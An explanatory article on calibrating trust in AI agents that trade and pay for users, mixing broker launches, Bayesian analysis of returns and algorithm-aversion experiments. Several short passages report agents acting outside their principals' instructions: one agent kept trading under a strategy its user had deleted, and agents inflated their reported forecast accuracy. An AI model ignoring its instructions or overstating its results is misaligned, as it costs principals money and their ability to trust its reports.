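# How users calibrate trust in AI agents they delegate money to

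## Handing money to an AI agent and what calibrated trust means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions for a person, such as trades or payments, rather than only advising. The principal is the person whose money is at stake and who gives the agent its authority. Since about 2010, small investors have had a more limited kind of automation called the robo-adviser, which builds and rebalances a portfolio by fixed rules or statistical models. During 2026, several American brokers began letting customers hand money to agents that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and take instructions in plain English. These customers have to decide how much money to hand over, how closely to watch the agent and when to take the money back. People make mistakes in these decisions by trusting the agent too much or too little. Research on such mistakes began long before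 these agents existed, first with autopilots and plant controls and later with forecasting software and robo-advisers.

### What a customer can delegate

The New York brokerage Public moved first. On 31 March 2026 it announced agents that watch the market and trade or move cash when conditions the customer has described are met (Public, 2026). In one of its examples, an agent has a standing instruction to sweep anything above $20,000 in a checking account into a stock portfolio. In another, an agent buys options if a fund that tracks the S&P 500 falls more than 1% in the first half hour of trading. The software asks follow-up questions until the instruction is complete, and the customer then switches it on.

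Robinhood, a much larger broker, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May. Its launch post (Robinhood, 2026) described a trading account that a customer's own agent can operate and a virtual credit card that the agent can shop with. Both work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. An investor could have the agent look for an overweight sector and rebalance, and a sneaker collector could have it buy a new release once the price drops below $300. Trading began with shares only. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that options followed shortly after and that crypto was next in line by July.

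That version suited people who already knew how to run an agent. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers use inside the ordinary app. The customer names the agent, picks a model and tells it what to do. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration for *Fortune* in which the instructions ranged from buying $200 of Ford stock to "Loops", standing orders that the agent carries out repeatedly, overnight if the customer likes.

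Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, while Robinhood's own post promised the agents "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. Either way, access is a poor guide to use, since only about one in 200 customers (over 150,000) had opened accounts for outside agents by then. By Robinhood's count, agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote of agents "transacting" that often, but that would be about 200 times a day per account, which is believable for price look-ups and very hard to believe for trades.

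On Robinhood's 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that agentic accounts held more than $250 million and that adoption was accelerating (Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. Dividing it by the September count of accounts gives about $1,700 each, against nearly $14,000 for the average Robinhood customer. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures are a month apart and an average hides the spread. Still, each account starts empty and users must deliberately move money into it, so the small average suggests that the typical early user handed over a trial sum.

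On 11 June, the crypto exchange Coinbase released Coinbase for Agents, a separate account that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade and pay. Coinbase gives the example of an agent that rebalances a portfolio to a set share of bitcoin. SoFi, an online bank and broker, followed on 23 June with Composer, which turns an investor's idea into an automated strategy. Finder noted that Kraken, another crypto exchange, has said agentic trading will be central to its next app.

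Payments by agents were still tiny when these products appeared. The crypto firm Keyrock put agent-based transactions at $73 million over a year, in a report cited in *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (Roberts, 2026). Visa processes $14.5 trillion, or about $1 million for every $5 in agent-based transactions.

### From advice to action

The term "AI agent" covers products that expose users to quite different risks, and it helps to start with plain advice and work up to the riskiest.

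A chatbot that recommends a fund can be wrong, but its user still has to place the order, and that step is a check on the recommendation. Someone who types in an order for $5,000 has at least seen the amount and had a moment to question it.

A robo-adviser removes that moment. The client gives it standing authority to trade without asking, so a mistake in the model or in the client's answers to the opening questionnaire repeats until somebody notices. But its range of actions is narrow. A service that only moves a portfolio back towards a target mix of funds cannot buy same-day options. The client's main risks are the market and a mix that doesn't suit them.

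Composer is close to this. SoFi (2026) contrasts it with tools that rely on AI to make trading decisions continuously. Composer's AI helps write fixed rules, which then do the trading. The investor can read the rules and run them on past prices before switching them on. Public similarly describes its agents as executing strategies exactly as the customer defined them. The customer takes on the risk that the rule is a bad one, or that something was lost in translating the English sentence into the rule. For example, software that correctly follows an instruction to sweep everything above $20,000 will do so even the day before a large tax bill is due.

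Delegating to an agent with discretion is a bigger step. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026), Coinbase users can ask for a single recommendation, set the agent to make one trade a day for a week, or give it a thesis and let it run a strategy alone. In the last case, nobody has specified beforehand what the agent will buy, so the user depends on the model's judgment in every trade and on how it interprets an instruction that may be vague. Testing on past prices is also less informative, because the same instruction can lead to different trades on different days or after a change of model.

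Letting an agent make payments carries different risks from letting it trade. A bad trade usually leaves the user with something they can sell, even if at a loss, while a bad payment may leave them with a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. A shopping agent also has to read pages written by people who want the sale, whereas an agent that trades an index fund has no seller trying to persuade it. In one workflow that SiliconANGLE describes, the agent both pays and trades. It spends a few cents on paywalled data, then trades based on its analysis of that data, so a bad purchase can lead directly to a bad investment.

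These products typically limit the agent to money or a card that the principal has assigned to it, and several offer confirmations, so the worst case is often losing the assigned sum rather than everything the principal owns. It is unsettled whether anyone would reimburse that loss. Roberts reports that Robinhood says hosting agents is not financial advice and likens acting on their suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. For now, it would be prudent for principals to assume that they will bear the loss themselves.

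### What people asked of chatbots before the broker products

The best large record of how much authority people want to give AI comes from just before these launches. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) collected 1.53 million messages that 6,304 people in the United States and India had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. They split long sessions into single-topic conversations, used a trained classifier to pick out those about financial services, and sorted these by how much authority the user was giving the AI.

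The scale has three levels. At "inform", the user wants facts or an explanation, such as how compound interest works. At "shape", the user wants analysis or advice about a choice, such as whether to refinance or which of two cards is better. At "act", the user wants the AI to do something, whether by following exact instructions (transfer £500 to John), applying a recurring rule (invest monthly), or using some discretion (find the best savings account and move my money there).

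Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services during the three months. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one conversation can contain several kinds of request.

| Level of authority | Share of US finance conversations | Share of Indian finance conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
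| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Given the size of the dataset, the bottom row represents roughly 45 American conversations and 15 Indian ones. Nearly all were instruction-led budgeting and tracking tasks. In both countries, the share of requests that let the AI choose and then carry out an action rounded to zero.

The data can't show that the public takes advice from AI but refuses to let it handle money, because they end five months before the first of the broker products described above, and few people type a request that they expect the software to be unable to fulfil. The measurement is also weakest for "act" requests, which matter most here. Real examples were so scarce that Bilal and colleagues trained the classifier for them mostly on synthetic ones (82% to 96%, depending on the type of request). The true share could plausibly be half or double the reported one, though it would still be small.

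The participants also opted in and received payment for their chat histories, which may select for people who are relaxed about sharing data with technology firms. Most were between 18 and 34 (58% of the American sample and 89% of the Indian one). Just over half of the Americans lived in households with an income under $50,000, compared with 30% of the population, so many of them had little to invest.

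The study is a useful baseline, and repeating it on data from late 2026 would be even more useful. But it measures requested authority and has no theory of trust. A person might decline to delegate because they doubt the AI, because they enjoy picking stocks, or because they have no savings. Distinguishing these reasons requires more precise terms.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

From here on, trust means the principal's belief that the agent will act competently and within its instructions. Reliance is how the principal acts on that belief, through the money they delegate, the limits they set, and the checks they skip. Trustworthiness is how competent the agent actually is and how closely it follows its instructions.

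How much people rely on an agent often doesn't match how much they trust it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the field's standard reference, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Reliance also depends on workload and on a person's confidence in doing the job by hand. A busy parent may let an agent do the grocery shopping without trusting it much, while a retired trader who trusts the same agent may give it no money because he enjoys trading. The average balance of about $1,700 in Robinhood agentic accounts is therefore evidence of how much the account holders rely on agents, and only indirect evidence of how much they trust them.

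Trusting an agent with money means trusting it both to be competent and to follow instructions. Suppose a user gives an agent $5,000 and tells it to keep at least $1,000 in cash. If the agent keeps the reserve but buys shares that any competent analyst would have avoided, it has failed in competence. If it spends the reserve on a share that then rises 30%, it has failed to follow instructions, but a user who looks only at the account balance would see a success.

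Judging an agent's obedience takes different evidence from judging its competence at investing. A principal can check obedience one trade at a time by comparing the activity log with the instruction, provided the instruction was clear enough to be broken. Competence can only be judged over many trades, and the results also reflect luck. A principal who looks only at the balance is using one noisy number to judge both.

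### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot the person's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. The two match along the diagonal. The person is over-trusting above that line and under-trusting below it. A user who believes a shopping agent gets 98 out of 100 orders right, when it gets 85 right, is over-trusting it by 13 percentage points.

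Lee and See add two further properties that matter when people delegate money. One is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one agent carries out 99 in 100 instructions correctly and another carries out 80, a principal who believes that each manages about 90 is almost exactly right on average. But that principal will split $4,000 evenly between them, giving too little to the better agent and too much to the worse one. Surveys that compare people's average trust in "AI" to handle their finances with its average performance would miss this error.

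Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of what the system does, or to a particular time. An agent may be reliable at moving an index portfolio back to its target mix but very bad at trading options. A principal whose trust is specific to the function gives it $10,000 for the first job and no permission for the second. Extending the permission because the agent has done well so far applies trust earned on an easy task to a hard one. Specificity over time means that trust changes when circumstances change. Robinhood's customers can choose among several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an agent can keep its name and account while a different model takes over its decisions. Good results under the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

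Calibrated reliance is harder to define than calibrated trust because reliance is measured in dollars and trust in probabilities, and knowing that an agent is 98% reliable doesn't by itself determine how much money to give it. A workable standard is the amount the principal would delegate, and the checks they would keep, if they knew how trustworthy the agent really was. The right amount differs from person to person. Two people may hold the same correct belief about an agent and rightly rely on it differently if only one of them can afford to lose $2,000.

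### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which includes failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after it raised too many false alarms.

Suppose a shopping agent saves its user $5 worth of time on every purchase, and a wrong purchase costs the user $60. If the agent errs with probability p, delegating is worth an average of 5 − 60p dollars per purchase, which is positive when p is below one in twelve, or about 8%.

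Suppose the principal believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 15%. They delegate and lose an average of $4 per purchase. This is misuse, and it can continue for months because 85 of every 100 purchases arrive as ordered. If the principal instead believes the rate is 15% when it is really 2%, they do the shopping themselves and forgo an average of $3.80 per purchase. This is disuse, and it is even harder to notice because missed savings don't appear on a statement.

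In a third case, the principal believes the rate is 2% when it is actually 5%. The trust is miscalibrated, but delegating is still the right choice and earns $2 a purchase. Miscalibrated trust does harm when it changes a decision, and the same error might well change a different one, such as whether to review each order before it goes out or raise the card's limit from $100 to $1,000. This is one reason to ask separately about the money, the limits and the checks.

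Both works draw largely on aviation, factories and other settings where trained people supervised machines and failures tended to be visible. Ordinary people who delegate money to an agent have no such training, and a falling market can make a sound agent look broken for weeks. The concepts still apply quite well to money, but whether people's habits carry over is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments tested simpler algorithms than today's agents.

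Those experiments focus on three tendencies. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human to an algorithm that does as well or better, or abandoning an algorithm faster than a human after the same error. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to advice or decisions because they come from an algorithm. Automation bias is following an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

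## What a record of returns can show about an agent

To judge whether a user trusts an agent too much or too little, we need to know what a careful observer would conclude from the same record. Pulling money out after one bad month is an overreaction only if one bad month is weak evidence, and doubling the stake after ten good months is a mistake only if those months are weaker evidence than they seem. Probability theory shows fairly definitely that trading returns reveal very little about an agent's competence in the time most people are willing to wait, though other kinds of evidence work faster.

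### What ten good months are worth

Suppose a skilled agent beats its benchmark, such as an index fund, in 55% of months, and an unskilled agent does so in 50%. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is skilled. The agent then beats the benchmark in ten of its first twelve months.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. The principal multiplies the odds that the agent is skilled by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is for a skilled agent than for an unskilled one.

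1. The prior odds of skill are 10 to 90, or 0.111.
2. Each winning month multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each losing month by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.
3. Ten wins and two losses multiply them by 1.1¹⁰ × 0.9² = 2.59 × 0.81 = 2.10.
4. The new odds are 0.111 × 2.10 = 0.233.
5. As a probability, that is 0.233/1.233, or about 19%.

After an agent wins ten or more months out of twelve, the odds are still more than four to one against skill. A skilled agent does this well only 4.2% of the time and an unskilled one 1.9%, so skill isn't a much better explanation than luck. This is hard to accept because the 1.9%, taken alone, makes luck look like a poor explanation.

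A single month barely changes the principal's belief that the agent is skilled. If the agent loses the thirteenth month, that belief should fall from 19% to about 17%. A skilled agent winning at the typical rate of 55 months in 100 would need about 37 years to raise the belief from 10% to 50%. The starting belief also matters a lot. A principal who began at 50% would end the same good year at 68%.

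### How long a record has to be

Counting wins ignores their size. The information ratio takes it into account. It is the agent's average yearly return above the benchmark, divided by how much that difference varies from year to year. An agent that beats an index fund by 3 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, has a ratio of 0.5. (With normally distributed returns, winning 55% of months corresponds to about 0.44, so this is much the same agent as before.)

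The t-statistic is the usual test of whether a record of returns could be luck, where t = information ratio × √years. It grows with the square root of time because the total gain grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. By convention, a t of about 2 counts as statistically significant.

| Information ratio | Years until expected t reaches 2 | Expected t after six months |
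|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Even 16 years of returns isn't really enough to identify an agent with a ratio of 0.5, because half of such agents would still fall short of t = 2 through bad luck. Detecting four out of five would take about 32 years.

No customer has a record like this. Robinhood began allowing outside agents in late May 2026, so its oldest agent accounts are just over six months old. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July and over 150,000 in late September, so about half of the September accounts had existed for less than three months.

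Researchers' tests are not much longer. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. The median test window was 12 months, and about a quarter were six months or shorter. Half of the trading tests deducted no trading costs. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran its live test for 50 trading days. Over that period, an agent with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 0.22.

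*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) provides the best check of this arithmetic on actual agents. It tests six models in three periods of the American stock market, each about a year long (a rally, a bear market and a crash), and measures their Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is like the information ratio but uses cash as the benchmark. In theory, a one-year record gives a 95% confidence interval about 3.9 units wide, and the median width across the paper's 26 runs was also 3.9. An agent with a respectable measured ratio of 1 could therefore easily be worthless or exceptionally good.

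Wang also found that two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Two customers who give the same model the same instruction could therefore see different results and draw opposite conclusions about it.

The account balance can also mislead a principal because most of the return may have come from the market. In Wang's median run, exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had significant alpha, the return left after subtracting those exposures. This doesn't prove that the agents lacked skill, since a year is hardly long enough to detect it. But Wang also compared each decision with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector, which gives many more data points. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, while chance would give the 50th. A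 10% prior that an off-the-shelf agent has skill therefore looks generous.

### Crashes that have not happened yet

These calculations assume that gains in good months are roughly as large as losses in bad months. Some strategies earn small, steady gains and then lose heavily, and for these a good record can be misleading.

Suppose an agent has gone 24 months without a crash. If the chance of a crash is p each month, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁴. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect. At 11.7% a month, an agent would have a 78% chance of crashing at least once in a year. The 11.7% is an upper limit rather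 than a best guess, but two years without a crash can't exclude it. Bringing the limit down to 1% a month would take about 25 years without a crash.

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) shows how a good record of returns can hide the risk of a large loss. Lo's invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, sells put options on the S&P 500, which are in effect insurance against the index falling more than about 7%. In a simulation using actual prices from 1992 to 1999, the fund returned 2,721%, against 367% for the index, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months. Its worst loss in the first 79 months was 2.8%. Then, in August and September 1998, it lost almost a third of its value, while the index fell 14%. The fund recovered by November, but an investor who saw only its returns from the first six years would have had no warning of the loss.

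*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a manager with no skill can beat a benchmark for years. To beat it by 4% this year, the manager can sell options that have at most a 3.8% chance of wiping out the fund, and invest the proceeds. If the options expire unused, the fund ends the year with 1.04 times what it would have had. A manager who repeats this every year has at least a (1/1.04)¹⁰, or 68%, chance of surviving ten years.

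If every unskilled agent behaved this way, and every skilled agent earned 4% every year, ten straight years of 4% returns would raise a user's belief that an agent is skilled from 10% to only 14%. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) proposes a test of skill that is valid for any distribution of returns. It relies on an unskilled manager having at most a 1-in-20 chance of growing a fund to 20 times what the same money would be worth in the benchmark. An agent that beat the benchmark by 4% a year would need 76 years to pass the test at the 5% level.

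Foster and Young were writing about managers who seek performance fees, but they note that investors are harmed just as much if the manager is sincere. The risk therefore extends to AI agents, which earn no such fee. If a customer asks for steady weekly income and the account permits option selling, an agent could adopt this strategy without anyone intending to deceive the customer.

### Picking the winner from many accounts

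Users usually hear about an agent because it did well, which can happen by chance. If a coin flip decided whether each of 150,000 accounts won or lost each month, about 146 of them (150,000/1,024) would win ten months in a row.

Suppose instead that 10% of the 150,000 agents are skilled in the sense used above. About 38 skilled agents and 132 unskilled ones would win all ten months, so 22% of the winners would be skilled. Bayes' rule gives the same 22% for one agent considered alone, so a principal with a sound prior can evaluate a winner without knowing how many others tried. A principal would be wrong to rule out luck just because an unskilled agent has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of such a run.

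Customers can create the same problem themselves by testing many rules on past prices and activating the one that did best. Lo calculates that the best of five strategies with no skill will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 over a year, on average. With 30 strategies, the figure is 2.04, which is higher than his option-selling fund's. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) corrects for this by raising the threshold for the best strategy each time the search tries another strategy. Only 9% of the trading tests in Zhang's audit included any such adjustment.

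Returns on real accounts are correlated, unlike coin flips. Correlation leaves the average number of ten-month winners at 146 but makes the actual number vary much more. In the extreme case, where every agent holds the same portfolio, either all 150,000 win ten months in a row or none do. Thousands of customers could have excellent records just because the market rose.

Some agents do behave like this. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two groups of agents that their firm ran for users, one of which traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. All of them ran on one model, but using different models helps less than one might hope. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same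 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of their behavior that mispricing didn't explain. If this part has variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between models, the average of N models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models reduces one part of the variance but not the other. In the paper's data, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many were added, so a large group of such models is only about as good as two independent ones. The scenarios were artificial, but someone whose friends' agents are all buying the same stock should probably not count each agent as a separate opinion.

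### From belief to money

A principal still has to turn a belief into a sum. In a standard model of portfolio choice, someone who delegates a share w of their savings gains μw on average and subtracts a penalty for risk of (γ/2)σ²w². Here μ is the agent's expected yearly return above cash, σ is its volatility, and γ is how strongly the person dislikes risk. The best share is where a little more delegation adds as much penalty as gain, which gives

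w = μ/(γσ²).

With μ at 4%, σ at 20% and γ at 4, the share is 0.04/(4 × 0.04), or 25%. A person with $20,000 would delegate $5,000.

The 4% depends on how likely the user thinks it is that the agent is skilled. Suppose a skilled agent would earn 8% above cash, and an unskilled one would earn 3% just from holding stocks. If the user puts the probability of skill at 10%, the expected return above cash, μ, is 3.5% and the share to delegate is 22%. Ten wins in twelve months raise the probability to 19%, μ to about 4% and the share to 25%. That record justifies moving about $600 more to the agent, far less than return chasers typically have in mind.

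Evidence about risk can justify much larger changes in the amount delegated, because σ is squared in the formula. Suppose the agent loses 20% of the $5,000 in a month. With a yearly volatility of 20%, the normal monthly swing is about 6%, so a loss this size should be extremely rare, and the principal may sensibly raise the estimate of σ to 30%. The right share is then 0.04/(4 × 0.09), or 11%, which is about $2,100 of the remaining $19,000. The agent still holds $4,000, so the principal should withdraw about $1,900. Withdrawing some money after a loss is therefore rational even if the principal thinks no worse of the agent's skill.

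If the same loss had not changed the principal's beliefs, for example because they already knew the agent was this volatile, the right share under the formula would still be 25%, or $4,750. The principal should then add $750 instead of withdrawing money. An experimenter who sees someone withdraw after a loss can't call it an error without knowing what they learned about risk from it.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of σ, and it fails badly for strategies with hidden crash risk. Lo warns that such methods can allocate far too much to funds like his Capital Decimation Partners, which had a yearly volatility of about 20% and earned about 39% above cash. With γ at 4, the formula gives an allocation of about 240% of the investor's savings, most of it borrowed.

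### Evidence from conduct

Users can judge whether an agent follows instructions much sooner than whether it trades well. Even a skilled trading agent underperforms its benchmark in 45% of months, so a losing month is weak evidence that an agent lacks skill. A single breach of a clear instruction is strong evidence that an agent is not obedient, because obedient agents almost never commit one.

Suppose a reliable agent breaks a clear instruction in one trade out of 1,000, and an unreliable agent in one out of 20. A principal who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the agent is unreliable should raise that to about 72% after one breach, because an unreliable agent is 50 times as likely to commit one. This is true whether the forbidden trade made or lost money. Sixty trades without a breach would lower the chance from 5% to about 0.3%, which would take about three months for an agent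 that trades once each trading day.

An agent's conduct can also reveal the risk of a crash before one happens. In the second group that Barton and colleagues studied, mostly practice accounts trading at live prices, agents borrowed to enlarge their bets. The median bet was five times the money behind it, in both calm and volatile markets. A principal could see that in the trade log long before a loss. Barton and colleagues prefer to measure agents' choices rather than their earnings, because choices can be read in a day and outcomes take weeks. Profit figures would not have revealed another of their findings, that one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

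The evidence has to be the log of actual trades, not the agent's account of itself. Agents that stated how far the price could move before they lost a position went on to lose it more often than those that didn't (5.8% against 1.2%). In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), agents built forecasting models and reported how well these predicted held-out data. In 39 of 162 runs, the reported correlation was more than 0.2 above the true one, which was typically just over 0.1. Most of these agents had tested their models on days that overlapped with the training data, and had not lied.

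A clean log is limited evidence too, because it shows only that the agent obeyed its limits in the conditions it has met, and obedience is only half of trustworthiness. An agent that ignores its limits only when prices collapse will have a clean log until they do, so the calculation for unseen crashes applies to conduct too.

### When the model or the prompt changes

An old record counts only to the extent that the same agent is still trading. A broker can replace the model in an update that the customer barely notices. If the customer thinks there is an even chance that the new version's skill is unrelated to the old one's, the 19% belief should fall halfway back to the prior of 10%, to about 14.5%.

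Changing the prompt can matter just as much. In Wang's tests, adding one prompt rule that asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average. The largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. Returns from before the rule was added came from a much riskier portfolio.

It isn't clear whether an agent's record becomes less reliable after a change of model or after a change of prompt or settings. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions, while users' risk settings strongly affected how much their agents borrowed. Bencsik and colleagues found that the choice of model explained less than half of the variation between runs on seven of ten prompts. Yet when the agents in their study staked virtual money on their own forecasts, those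 using Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% and those using GPT-5.6 Sol returned 2.2%. For now, it seems wise to discount the record after either change, and to discount its evidence about risk most heavily when the prompt or settings have changed.

### A formal model of how trust moves

Everything so far describes how trust should move. Researchers on human trust in automation have also built models of how it does move, and the beta-distribution model is a simple one that allows a direct comparison. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust is

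α/(α + β).

Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. If both amounts equal 1, the update is Bayes' rule for learning an unknown success rate. If wᶠ is larger than wˢ, a failure counts more than a success.

Take a person who starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so that trust is 60%. Using the values from one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, wˢ = 20 and wᶠ = 50, a success raises trust to 80/120, or 67%, while a failure lowers it to 60/150, or 40%. As the totals grow, each new experience matters less and trust settles down. For an agent that succeeds with probability r, it settles at

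rwˢ/(rwˢ + (1 − r)wᶠ).

For a shopping agent that gets 90% of orders right, the person's trust settles at 78%, so they under-trust it however long they use it. Their trust would settle at 33% for a trading agent that beats its benchmark in 55% of months, and at 29% for one that beats it half the time by chance. Someone who updates their trust this way would never trust a skilled trading agent much, and would barely distinguish it from an unskilled one.

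Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task, in which drones flagged possible threats with 70% to 90% reliability. Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error in predicting reported trust was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The model did not fit some participants whose trust swung up and down throughout, or four who almost always reported very low trust whatever the drones did.

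The model should apply better to payments than to trading. It assumes that each task clearly succeeds or fails, that the person finds out immediately, and that the system's ability never changes. A grocery order nearly fits these assumptions. A trade's result is a matter of degree, may take months to become clear, and depends partly on the market. The model would also count a $5 loss the same as a $5,000 one. The participants did all 100 rounds in about an hour, with none of their own savings at risk.

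A later extension, *TIP* (2023), models how trust in an agent spreads between people. If a friend trusts the agent more than the user does, the user's total of good experiences grows in proportion to the gap and to how much the user trusts the friend. This could easily mislead people about trading agents, because friends whose accounts have made money are probably the most likely to talk about them.

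## First choices between an algorithm and a human

A model that updates trust after each success or failure needs a starting value, but a customer who has just opened an agent account has no experience to base one on. Experiments on people's first choice between an algorithm and a human seem to contradict each other, with some finding algorithm aversion and others algorithm appreciation. Much of the conflict arises because researchers offered people different alternatives to the algorithm. Several other popular explanations do poorly in direct tests.

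### The same advice under two labels

To isolate the effect of the label, researchers can give everyone identical advice and change only its stated source. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could revise their estimate. The researchers truthfully told some people that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others that it was the average of those estimates.

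The outcome was the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

People moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 30% when the label said it came from a human. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would end at 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human label. Other tasks gave similar results.

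| Task | People | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, advice from many people | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| Body weight, advice from one person | 102 | 50% | 35% |

The gap was a little over 0.4 standard deviations in the three experiments for which Logg and colleagues report it, so the label had a moderate effect and the two groups overlapped a lot. The 119 researchers who predicted the results of the romantic attraction task expected people to weight the human advice 14 percentage points more heavily, but people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice.

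People can give an algorithm more weight than a human and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's estimate, while the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates. Participants would have been most accurate if they had moved their own estimates about halfway towards the single person's and adopted the average outright. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they under-trusted both, the algorithm by a wider margin.

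In all these experiments the human source was an anonymous member of the public. Önkal and colleagues (2009) instead gave people identical stock price forecasts and attributed them either to a human expert or to a statistical method. People moved their own forecasts further towards the advice when it was attributed to the expert. This result is compatible with the earlier ones if people rank an algorithm above a stranger but below an expert.

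Experts may be less willing to take advice, including from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues gave the same four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals put little weight on advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for instance), so the comparison is only suggestive. But it gives some reason to expect that experienced traders will be slower than novices to hand money to an agent.

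### Choosing between an algorithm and oneself

Many customers who consider an agent are choosing between it and doing the job themselves, rather than between it and a human adviser. To test how much this matters, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate an American state's rank by number of departing air passengers, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Before seeing any data, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

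The two groups were almost equally confident in the algorithm, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72, but people were more confident in their own estimates (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). The drop of 22 percentage points therefore seems to come from people's greater confidence in themselves, not from a lower opinion of algorithms.

In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) found much lower use of an algorithm that was even easier to justify. They had 160 German students build four small portfolios each. In the simplest task, two shares each paid 8 units or nothing with equal probability, independently of each other, and students had to pick either two of the same share or one of each. The payment was the dividend divided by the portfolio's variance, so two of the same share earned 8/64, or 0.125, on average, and one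 of each earned 8/32, or 0.25. In harder tasks the two shares rose and fell together, so mixing them did not help.

Students could do each task themselves or delegate it to a robo-adviser. The robo-adviser always chose the best portfolio, and students knew this from the instructions. They delegated 258 of 640 decisions, or 40%, and got 137 of the other 382 right. The 53 students who never delegated could expect to earn €6.36, compared with €8.13 for the 34 who always did.

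Filiz and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The students were clearly making a costly mistake, but nobody could delegate to a human, so the experiment can't show that they made it because the adviser was an algorithm. They may have enjoyed the puzzle or overrated their own ability. Some who declined to delegate lost nothing, because they found the right answer.

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, ran the comparison that was missing. They recruited 550 people from the Swedish working population, who made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 kronor (about $11) among two or five risky assets. Afterwards, each could replace their own decisions with somebody else's. The researchers randomly determined who that would be:

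- 37.9% delegated to an investment algorithm.
- 25.9% delegated to a finance professional who would earn exactly what the client earned.
- 16.9% delegated to a finance professional on a flat fee.

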